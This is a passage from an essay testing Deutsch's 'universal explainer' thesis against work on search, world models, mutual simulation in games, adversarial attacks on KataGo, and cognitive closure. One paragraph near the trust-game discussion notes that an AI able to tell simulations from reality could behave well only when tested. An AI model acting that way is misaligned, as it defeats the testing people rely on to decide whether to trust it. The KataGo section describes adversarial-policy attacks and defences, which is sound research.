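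People can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason to think that even a very intelligent system would need exponential time for many kinds of search. Fortnow adds that results researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other proofs. The new algorithm doesn't speed up some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The 1981 theorem about chess is unaffected because it doesn't rely on the hypothesis.

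The algorithm won't help anyone plan in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. Those programs derive a new condition from each dead end, which lets them skip other choices that would fail for the same reason.

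This episode shows that a faster way to search may exist even when nobody has found one, but not that smarter systems will find usable shortcuts everywhere. Once a shortcut is published, anyone can add it to their own tools.

### A library of every book

A universal simulator can easily produce the right answer to any question if it is allowed to produce all the wrong ones too. Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story *The Library of Babel* describes a library of every possible 410-page book with 40 lines per page, about 80 characters per line and 25 different characters. That makes 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books. They include a proof or disproof of every conjecture that can be settled in 410 pages, and a correct account of how to cure each curable disease.

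The library is useless because its readers can't tell which book is right. For every correct book about a disease, more than 31 million others differ from it in exactly one character, and some of those give a fatal dose. A catalogue wouldn't help, because there are so many books that a typical catalogue number, written in the same 25 characters, would be as long as the book. Finding the number would be as hard as writing the book.

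A program of a few lines can print a library of every possible book. The program can be this short, even though its output contains every answer, because all the information lies in choosing a book. Similarly, a person who could simulate every possible mind or future would know nothing more than before until they could recognise the one they wanted.

How hard it is to recognise a right answer depends on the question. A proof in a formal language is easy to recognise because a computer can check each line, so a reader with unlimited time would eventually find one. A reader looking for a cure has to test the candidates on patients, or on a simulator of the human body good enough to replace them. If the question is what a country ought to do about its pensions, there may be no test, in which case unlimited time doesn't help.

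### The same network with and without search

With AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, researchers can measure how much each part of a planner contributes. The program, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), started with the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

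The search follows a line of play through the simulator, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that have led to good positions so far and that the network rates highly. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of that position to update the scores of the moves that led there. After many such lines, the program plays the move that the search has tried most often.

Silver and colleagues also had the network play without any search, by making the move it gave the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

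| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 points. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The simulator was very valuable, but only together with good proposals and scores. At the start of training, the program had the same perfect simulator and search, but played almost at random.

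The network alone was still a strong player, although it never looked ahead. Some of this strength came from earlier searches, because training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search would choose. In this way, a system can store the results of planning and later play well without planning again.

### Search in place of a stronger model

If search adds so much, a weaker model might match a stronger one by searching more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. Within the range of the experiments, a less trained program could catch up, but it had to do the extra computation in every game.

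Language models can search by writing many answers and picking one. With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of success in 300 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs three million for the same chance, and for some problems p is so small that no amount of computing is enough.

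Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, had small models search for solutions to mathematics problems, using a separate model to score the steps. With the best search settings, a model with three billion parameters solved more problems than one with 405 billion that didn't search, on both a set of competition-style problems and a harder set from a real competition. However, other researchers had trained the scorer specifically to judge mathematical reasoning, so the comparison is between a large model alone and a small model combined with a specialized scorer.

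Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts, the original models solved more of the problems at least once. The training seems mainly to have made the models better at choosing answers they could already produce. But the researchers used an answer key to check every attempt, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A user without an answer key would have to find the right answer among the wrong ones, as a reader would in Borges's library, though on a much smaller scale.

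Most real checkers make mistakes, and this puts a ceiling on what search can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied it in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, using programming tasks where a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and with probability f it is wrong but passes anyway. The model discards everything else and tries again, so the program it finally submits is right with probability

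p / (p + f).

If p is 20% and f is 10%, this is 67%, however long the model searches. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead. On the tasks Stroebl and colleagues used, weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no amount of extra search let them match a sufficiently strong model.

These results partly support Deutsch's argument. A weaker system with more time can match a stronger one if it produces the right answer often enough and a reliable checker can recognise that answer. When the checker is unreliable, extra speed isn't enough, and people have to improve the checker. Deutsch would say they can learn to do this, but it is a different task from adding hardware.

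### Is simulation the core of intelligence?

Jacob Cannell gives simulation a much larger role in a LessWrong post, *Dreams of AIXI*. Cannell points out that running Hutter's ideal agent AIXI on an unlimited computer would mean simulating whole universes. On this view, "simulation is the core of intelligence", and human thinking is an approximate form of simulation. Cannell infers that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will run detailed simulations, whatever its goals, and even that we almost certainly live in one.

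The four steps of planning fit into a few lines of code, and nearly all the other information AIXI needs is in its model of the world. But if AIXI ran the same programs without comparing the rewards of different plans, it would do nothing.

Cannell's own example has the same parts besides simulation. An advanced civilisation simulates the future of planets that have life, rates the outcomes by some ethical theory, and then considers how to intervene. One reply to the post adds that listing all programs of length n takes memory exponential in n, so the universe we observe is too small for this kind of search. A real planner has to choose what to simulate, but AIXI does not.

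A theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues better supports the view that simulation is essential. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they prove that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes jams, and a questioner doesn't know how often. The questioner offers the agent a choice between two goals: to have the door open at most k times in 100 tries, or more than k times. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. The value of k at which its choice switches reveals the probability that the door opens. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives a complete model, and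 using more tries makes it more accurate.

The original proof assumes the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't. It also extends it to less general agents, since it only needs goals made up of two alternatives. The theorem doesn't cover a specialist like AlphaGo Zero's network, which pursues the single goal of winning at Go.

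Richens and colleagues contrast their result with planning, which works out how to act from a model and a goal. They work out the model from an agent's actions and goals, so they prove that broad ability requires a model, not that a model is enough. The beginner at chess has a perfect model of the game and a clear goal, and still plays badly. More time to think would help, but on a large enough board no technology could provide enough.

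People could also use the theorem to learn from a smarter system. If the system answers enough questions like the one about the door, they can recover its model of the world without its code. This would be useful if, for example, the model accurately predicted how a new drug affects the liver. They would still have to do their own planning with the model, and the system could refuse to answer or make misleading choices.

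*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a useful model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Someone planning a train journey uses a timetable. An exact simulation of every wheel wouldn't help, because it would run too slowly to compare many routes. Planning well includes deciding what to leave out of a model, and being able to run any simulation doesn't give a system that ability.

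## Systems that can simulate each other

In a contest, a planner's model of the world has to include the opponent, and the opponent may have a model of the planner. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this matters. Two players, the matcher and the evader, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show it. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins are the same, and the evader wins a dollar if they differ.

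If both players are deterministic programs, a matcher that has the evader's code and can finish running it before choosing wins every round by copying the result. An evader with the matcher's code and enough time to run it wins every round by doing the opposite of what the matcher will choose, as in the diagonal argument against predictors.

The matcher and the evader can't both win by emulating each other. A program that emulates its opponent and then acts on the result takes more steps than the opponent does. If each emulated the other, each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible. If they tried, the matcher would run the evader, which would run the matcher, and so on until time ran out.

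A player of matching pennies can avoid all this by tossing the coin. If the toss is fair and the opponent can't foresee how it will land, the player wins half the rounds on average, however intelligent the opponent is.

### Using a chess program's code to beat it

Jacob Cannell, who argued that simulation is the core of intelligence, thinks it gives a much more general advantage. In the discussion of *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell claimed that anyone with a perfect simulation of a chess program could add a few lines of code and get a program that is strictly better than the original in all respects.

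Copying the original's moves only leads to a tie. To win, the new program has to find a line of play in which the original makes a mistake, and having the code makes this much easier. White needs an answer to every possible reply from an unknown opponent, but a deterministic program gives only one reply in each position, so White can beat it by repeating the moves from a single game in which it was checkmated. Someone with a printout of the code could search for such a game for months and then play it from memory.

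The search may still take a long time. If the original takes ten seconds per move, testing one 40-move game on the same hardware takes nearly seven minutes. With three plausible moves at each turn, there are about 10¹⁹ such games, so the searcher needs good ideas about which to try.

Having a program's code does not always help someone build a program that beats it. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, even to an opponent built using its code. If a chess program chooses at random between moves it rates equally, the game will soon differ from one prepared in advance. If the new program has the same ten seconds per move as the original, running the original once uses all of that time.

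Cannell's claim is therefore right only under certain conditions. Someone with more time and the code of a deterministic program that has weaknesses can copy the program's moves against everyone else and play a prepared win against the program itself. This is an advantage for a universal simulator, but it depends on premise 3, that people can obtain the smarter system's program.

### How much more the winner needs

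In Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), two deterministic programs play matching pennies repeatedly without access to each other's code. Each sees only the record of earlier rounds. Hibbard adapted one of Legg's proofs to show that, for any limit on the evader's length and running time, some matcher eventually predicts every move of every evader within the limit. The same is true with the roles reversed.

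Like Legg's predictors, the winner tries out the programs that its opponent could be. It doesn't need the opponent's code, but it does need vastly more computing time. Hibbard described the game as an arms race in computing resources, and his experiments with small programs suggested that the side with more resources also wins when both sides have few.

Elchanan Ben-Porath had already studied how much larger the stronger side must be to gain an advantage in repeated zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses. In his paper *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), each side plays using a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The automaton's state determines its move, and the opponent's move helps determine its next state. Ben-Porath proved that when both automata are large, the side with the larger one gains almost nothing unless its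 automaton is exponentially larger.

In matching pennies, one player can toss a coin 100 times before the game and build a 100-state automaton that plays the results in order, over and over. An opponent that knows the sequence can win every round with only 100 states too, because it just has to keep track of its place in the sequence. An opponent that doesn't know the sequence has to learn it during the game, and a machine that can remember any 100-bit sequence needs 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

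Having the code therefore reduces the number of states needed from 10³⁰ to 100. Even 10³⁰ states require only about 100 bits of memory, and any phone has billions. But the memory needed grows very quickly. Ben-Porath's theorem implies that against an opponent with only 50 bits of memory, which can have 2⁵⁰ states, a player might need on the order of 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes. This is a worst case, because the opponent's table of rules would itself have to be enormous. If the opponent runs a short program, there is much less to learn, although finding the program may still take too long.

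### Two systems that predict each other

Two systems can't both predict each other, even by a cleverer method than emulation. The physicist David Wolpert proved this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), and his proof doesn't depend on how the systems work or on the laws of physics.

Wolpert considers devices that someone can set up with a yes-or-no question about the world. Suppose people can choose the questions for two such devices independently. They ask the first device whether the second will answer yes, and the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

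The first device is in the matcher's position and the second is in the evader's. At most one of them can be right about the other on every question, but the theorem doesn't determine which. It could be the less intelligent one, for example if only it has a copy of the other's code.

A system can also, in principle, simulate the whole world, including itself, even though this seems to lead to an endless series of simulations inside simulations. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves this for a universe made up of a computer and its surroundings, which change step by step according to rules that a Turing machine can calculate. The computer's memory can grow as needed. For any future moment, some program lets the computer calculate the complete state of the universe at that moment, including the computer's own state.

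However, the computer always finishes simulating a chosen moment after that moment has passed. If it had finished by then, its memory at that moment would consist of a description of its surroundings and a description of that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer does little more than count steps until the chosen moment arrives. It then works out the state of its surroundings at that moment and adds this to a record of its own state.

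Therefore, no system, whether a person or something smarter, can use a complete simulation of a world that contains it to decide what to do next. But the proof covers only complete descriptions, so it leaves open whether a system can predict part of the world, such as a rival's next move, in time to act on it.

Two systems can model each other consistently if they predict probabilities rather than certain outcomes. AIXI can't do this, because its hypotheses don't include agents like itself. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor solve the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They give every agent access to an imaginary oracle that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

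An agent can ask the oracle whether a program's probability of outputting a 1 is above some threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. In matching pennies, the oracle's answers are consistent only if each player is equally likely to show heads or tails, so both players break even on average.

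Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, even in games whose rules they don't know at the start. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. No computer can run the oracle exactly, but programs can approximate it more and more closely. All the players have the same oracle, so the result doesn't cover a smarter system playing against a simpler one.

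### An agent that simulates its predictor

Being able to simulate the other side can even make a system worse off. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

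| | Player takes only the closed box | Player takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

The predictor usually has the greater powers. In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher reversed this in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Vladimir Slepnev published on LessWrong the following year. The predictor can't run the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor in full. The game then goes as follows:

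1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the million is in the box.
2. The agent now treats the prediction as a settled fact. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor knows that the agent reasons in this way, so it has left the closed box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that can't run the predictor gets $1,000,000, because the predictor correctly predicts that it will take only the closed box. The first agent has more speed and memory than the simpler agent or the predictor, and adding more wouldn't help.

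The powerful agent's difficulty comes from how it uses the simulation, although one could object that the problem simply rewards a certain kind of agent, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to take one box. The agent would do better if it committed to taking one box before running the predictor, provided the predictor could recognise the commitment. So a more capable agent may need to stay simple enough in some respects for a weaker one to understand it.

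### Paying to simulate

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) instead studies games in which the player that can simulate has its own interests, and each simulation reduces its payoff.

In the main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Alice loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines, and neither gains anything.

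Suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would be tempted to save the $7,000. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it, while Bobble tells the AI to defect 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average whether she simulates or not. Bobble gains $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects, because defecting earns it $150,000 only when Alice hasn't simulated the AI.

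Both sides are better off than without simulation, although the old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, is still possible. Oddly, if the price falls to $1,000, Alice doesn't simulate more often. Instead, Bobble defects only 1% of the time.

In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, only the simulator can gain from simulation. In other games, simulation can leave the simulator worse off, even if simulating is free and optional. The following table shows such a game. The simulator picks a row, the other player picks a column, and the simulator's payoff comes first.

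| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore picks Down, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the column player expects to be simulated, it can pick Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. The row player does worse because it is known to simulate, which lets the column player commit first.

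Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the money with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the other partner won't try to steal the money. But if that partner can easily simulate how the first one chooses the password, they can steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

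| Game | Effect of cheap simulation on the simulator | Effect on the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | Can gain | Can gain |
| Matching pennies | Gains | Loses |
| Up, Down, Left and Right | Can lose | Can gain |
| Shared business with a password | Loses | Loses |

All these results assume that the simulation reveals exactly what the other side will do, even if that side chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers simulation that reveals only the probability of each move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it this way reveals nothing useful.

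This kind of simulation doesn't help in the trust game either. In the 2024 version, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, and a simulation costs her $2,000. The robot's owner, Bob, gains $20,000 if it cooperates and $100,000 if it defects. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to about 84%, where trusting the robot still earns Alice $800 on average if she has already paid for the simulation. But $800 doesn't cover the $2,000 simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and she walks away.

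The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially without the robot being able to tell, for example by keeping her money somewhere safer but less profitable. Bob now has to make the robot cooperate more than about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust, which would earn him much less. At 88%, full trust earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, which more than covers the cost. The result therefore depends on what else the simulator could do with the information. Random choices can also protect both sides from too much simulation. If a robot picks the password in the business example at random, a simulator that sees only the probabilities can't steal the money, and the partners can work together.

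People who have an AI's code are in Alice's position because they can run copies of the AI before relying on it, while the AI usually has no comparable copy of them. But the 2023 paper points out that the other party might supply fake code or change the real code afterwards. This kind of testing also requires that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality, which may become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable. A smarter system that noticed the difference could choose to behave well only in simulations.

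### When both sides can simulate

In the trust games, only one side can simulate the other. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, studied games in which both players can watch simulations of their own meeting. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

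Before two AI agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated agents also see a simulation, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a 1% chance of refusing each time. When it refuses, the agents at that level must choose immediately. The agents one level above see the result and then choose, and this repeats up to the real pair. Only the real pair's choices bring any payoff.

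On average there are about 99 simulated pairs for each real one, and no agent can tell whether it is real or simulated. An agent that defects gains only if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it may see the defection and respond by defecting. Both agents can therefore do best by cooperating as long as every simulation they have seen shows cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the situation is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Some possible outcomes are unfair, because one side can also demand more than its share by threatening to defect.

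If only the real agents had the device, cooperation would break down. They would know that they were real and that nobody was watching a simulation of them, so each would defect.

A small chance of stopping also solves the original problem of two matching-pennies players that emulate each other, but neither benefits. Suppose each program tosses a coin 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program. The chain of emulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program tosses a coin, and the levels above copy or reverse the result, so each player wins half the rounds.

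### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence that access to a stronger system can help a weaker one comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

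KataGo works and learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't look at the parameters.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training computation.

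The second adversary found a deeper weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

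The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs can beat the adversary because it plays badly apart from this one trick. So winning a direct contest doesn't show that a system is better at the game in general, and a much stronger player can lose to a weaker one that has studied it.

The adversary usually didn't need to emulate KataGo exactly. Its standard method used the network's immediate choice of move and ignored KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues also tried emulating the full search, which takes far more computation. This didn't help the second adversary in the cases they had enough computing power to test, where KataGo examined up to 128 positions per move. But it raised the first adversary's win rate from 15% to 88% when KataGo examined eight positions per move. One reply to Cannell was that intelligent agents would seldom run complete copies of each other, because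 models that need less computation would be enough. The Go experiments suggest that this is often true, but not always.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other people have since beaten several top Go programs in the same way. This supports Deutsch's view that people can learn to use what their tools discover, although a machine had to find the weakness first.

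### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include positions with rings of stones in its training. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

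*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

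| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
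| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

New adversaries beat all three defences, though two of the defences made attacks harder. All but one of the adversaries used variations on the ring, which people find similar and easy to handle. The other got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason and then exploited a rule against repeating positions. This worked in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but less often when it searched more.

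A comment on *Beyond the board*, an online summary of this research, offers a plausible explanation. Rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them, and what it learns about other large groups doesn't carry over. Each adversary then finds one of many remaining weaknesses and keeps exploiting it.

Defending against a known attack is much easier. In the nine rounds of training, at 256 positions per move, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. Then the next adversary usually found a way to beat it, at least when KataGo searched little. As in matching pennies, the advantage tends to go to whichever side can study a fixed copy of the other and move last. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept learning while an attacker looked for its weaknesses. Keeping the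 program's network secret would also make attacks harder, though the trick did work on some programs the adversary had never trained against.

According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the project released its first version with support for transformers in July 2026 and began using them in its main training run in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of them against the ring attack, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate suggests that changing the network type won't be enough to stop it.

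## Understanding a discovery and making one

The Go expert who learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games could use it to win without a computer, but he hadn't discovered it. Deutsch calls people universal explainers, by which he means that they can come to understand any discovery that any system makes, and could also have made it themselves. Being able to run any program doesn't prove either claim, since the person in the Chinese room can run the program without understanding a word of the conversation.

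### The charge of appealing to the supernatural

Deutsch thinks that believing some truths are beyond human understanding, even with the help of computers, is an appeal to the supernatural. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he writes that one might as well have kept the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld.

This doesn't follow, because a truth could have a good explanation that people can't grasp. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make atoms supernatural. To rule out such truths, Deutsch needs the premise that a being that can explain some things can explain everything that has an explanation, which is close to what he set out to show.

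The charge works better as advice about which explanations to accept. Someone who says winter comes for a reason only gods can understand has explained nothing, and could say the same about anything else. But someone who suspects that some truths are beyond human minds isn't offering that suspicion as an explanation.

Deutsch argued more broadly in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), an interview with Sam Harris, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. If something remained impossible however much people knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and some law would have to explain it.

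Harris replied with a story about two surgeons on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. They know how to remove a friend's appendix but have nothing to cut with. Deutsch agreed that there are gaps like this, and said that the laws of physics account for them, because the surgeons are in a particular place with particular materials. The same could be true of human brains. They are particular objects with a particular evolutionary history, and they may lack something that a certain idea requires. Explaining that lack wouldn't require a new law of physics. Deutsch would say that people can alter their brains, just as the surgeons could send for metal. But unlike the surgeons, people wouldn't know what they needed.

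### Cognitive closure

In 1989 the British philosopher Colin McGinn called this possibility cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. McGinn thought this was why nobody had explained how brains produce consciousness. He argued that people can learn about consciousness only through introspection and about neurons only through observation, so they have no way to form the concept that would connect the two.

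McGinn held that the missing link is an ordinary natural property of the brain, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand. Closure is relative to a mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp something a rat can't.

Harris raised a similar worry, that an alien might have no more success explaining the universe to people than a person would have teaching quantum computing to a chicken. Deutsch answered that there is only one kind of information processing, the kind Turing described. He said the chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. If the alien's ideas needed more memory than a human brain has, people could add memory.

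This answer shows that an enlarged human brain could hold the alien's ideas, but not that people could get to those ideas from the ones they have now. McGinn's argument also has a gap, because scientists often form concepts that neither observation nor introspection gives them, such as that of a quantum field, by guessing and then testing what follows from the guess. McGinn would have to show that no series of guesses could lead to the missing concept, and a few centuries without success are weak evidence for that.

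Nobody can prove that some ideas are beyond human understanding by explaining one, because a successful explanation would show that people can understand it. But if a smarter system kept solving problems with an idea it couldn't teach to anyone, despite long and honest efforts on both sides, that would be good but indirect evidence that people can't understand the idea.

### Following every step and missing the point

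A five-year-old who can add could also learn the rules of Boolean logic, in which "1 and 1" makes 1 and "1 and 0" makes 0. With endless patience and paper, the child could then carry out any computation. But the child wouldn't know what the symbols were for, and couldn't work out a forgotten rule. An engineer who built a machine that simulated a human brain atom by atom, and proved that it worked, might understand the mind inside it as little as the child understands the computation.

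Deutsch attributes to Einstein the remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The pencil helped because Einstein read his notes, remembered the important points and used them in his later thinking. Someone who emulates a brain on paper also produces notes, but these are billions of numbers, none of which is an important point to remember.

The child will eventually grow up and understand what the logic was for. Deutsch expects that adults who meet a superhuman idea will also come to understand it, so their being slow at first doesn't refute him. A critic could say that an adult who needed a much larger brain to understand the idea would be like the grown-up child, unable to explain it to their former self. Deutsch can accept this too, but then his claim is about what people could become.

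Wolfram takes up this possibility in his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which is enough for a language in which people can combine words into endless new sentences. A cat has far fewer and no such language. Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons could do, and whether people could even imagine it. In his view, most complex processes have no shortcuts for any brain to find, however big. But there are always more special cases that do have shortcuts, and a bigger brain could have concepts for more of them.

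If Wolfram is right, having more neurons can lead to abilities that seem different in kind, as language seems compared with anything a cat can do. Deutsch would count the extra neurons as memory, which people can add by writing things down. But more memory alone can't give people new concepts, just as it wouldn't give a cat language.

### Literacy, twins and IQ

If every healthy person is a universal explainer, it seems odd that so many adults struggle to read a form. When Patel asked Deutsch about Americans with very low literacy, Deutsch blamed software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. Patel then asked why anyone would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch cited Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work. In a society where every good job required Mandarin, Hall would end up with a bad one, and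 people might mistakenly conclude that something was wrong with his brain.

The literacy figures give Deutsch some support. They come from a 1992 survey that tested people in English. Of those at the lowest level, about a quarter were immigrants, many of whom were still learning English, about a third were 65 or older, and most had not finished school. Many of the low scores are therefore weak evidence of what these people could have learned in better circumstances.

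The twins are harder for him to explain. Patel gave a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. The best-known study, which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues published in 1990, found about 0.7. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so two strangers differ by about 17 points on average. With a correlation of 0.8, twins differ by only about 8.

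Deutsch suggested to Patel that the real cause might be something nobody had thought to measure, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. He made a better point earlier in the conversation, that software can be genetic too, which only means it is there at the beginning. If twins inherit similar interests or ways of learning, their scores will be close even if their brains are equally good hardware. The correlation therefore can't separate hardware from software, but it does show that genes have a large influence on IQ scores in the populations researchers have studied.

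IQ scores can change even though genes strongly influence them. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the 20th century, which is much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. The evidence shows that people differ greatly in how easily they learn, that much of the difference is inherited, and that circumstances also matter a lot. Nobody has tested whether someone with a low score could understand quantum computing after 50 years of excellent teaching.

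Deutsch's view is hard to refute partly because he can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or motivation. Harris asked him to imagine that everyone with an IQ above 100 had died in 1850, leaving only people who could never understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that something like this had happened. For almost all of human existence, he said, people had the capacity for science but didn't use it because their cultures were wrong. He adds in his 2019 essay that these cultures suppressed new ideas so effectively that hardly anything changed for hundreds of thousands of years.

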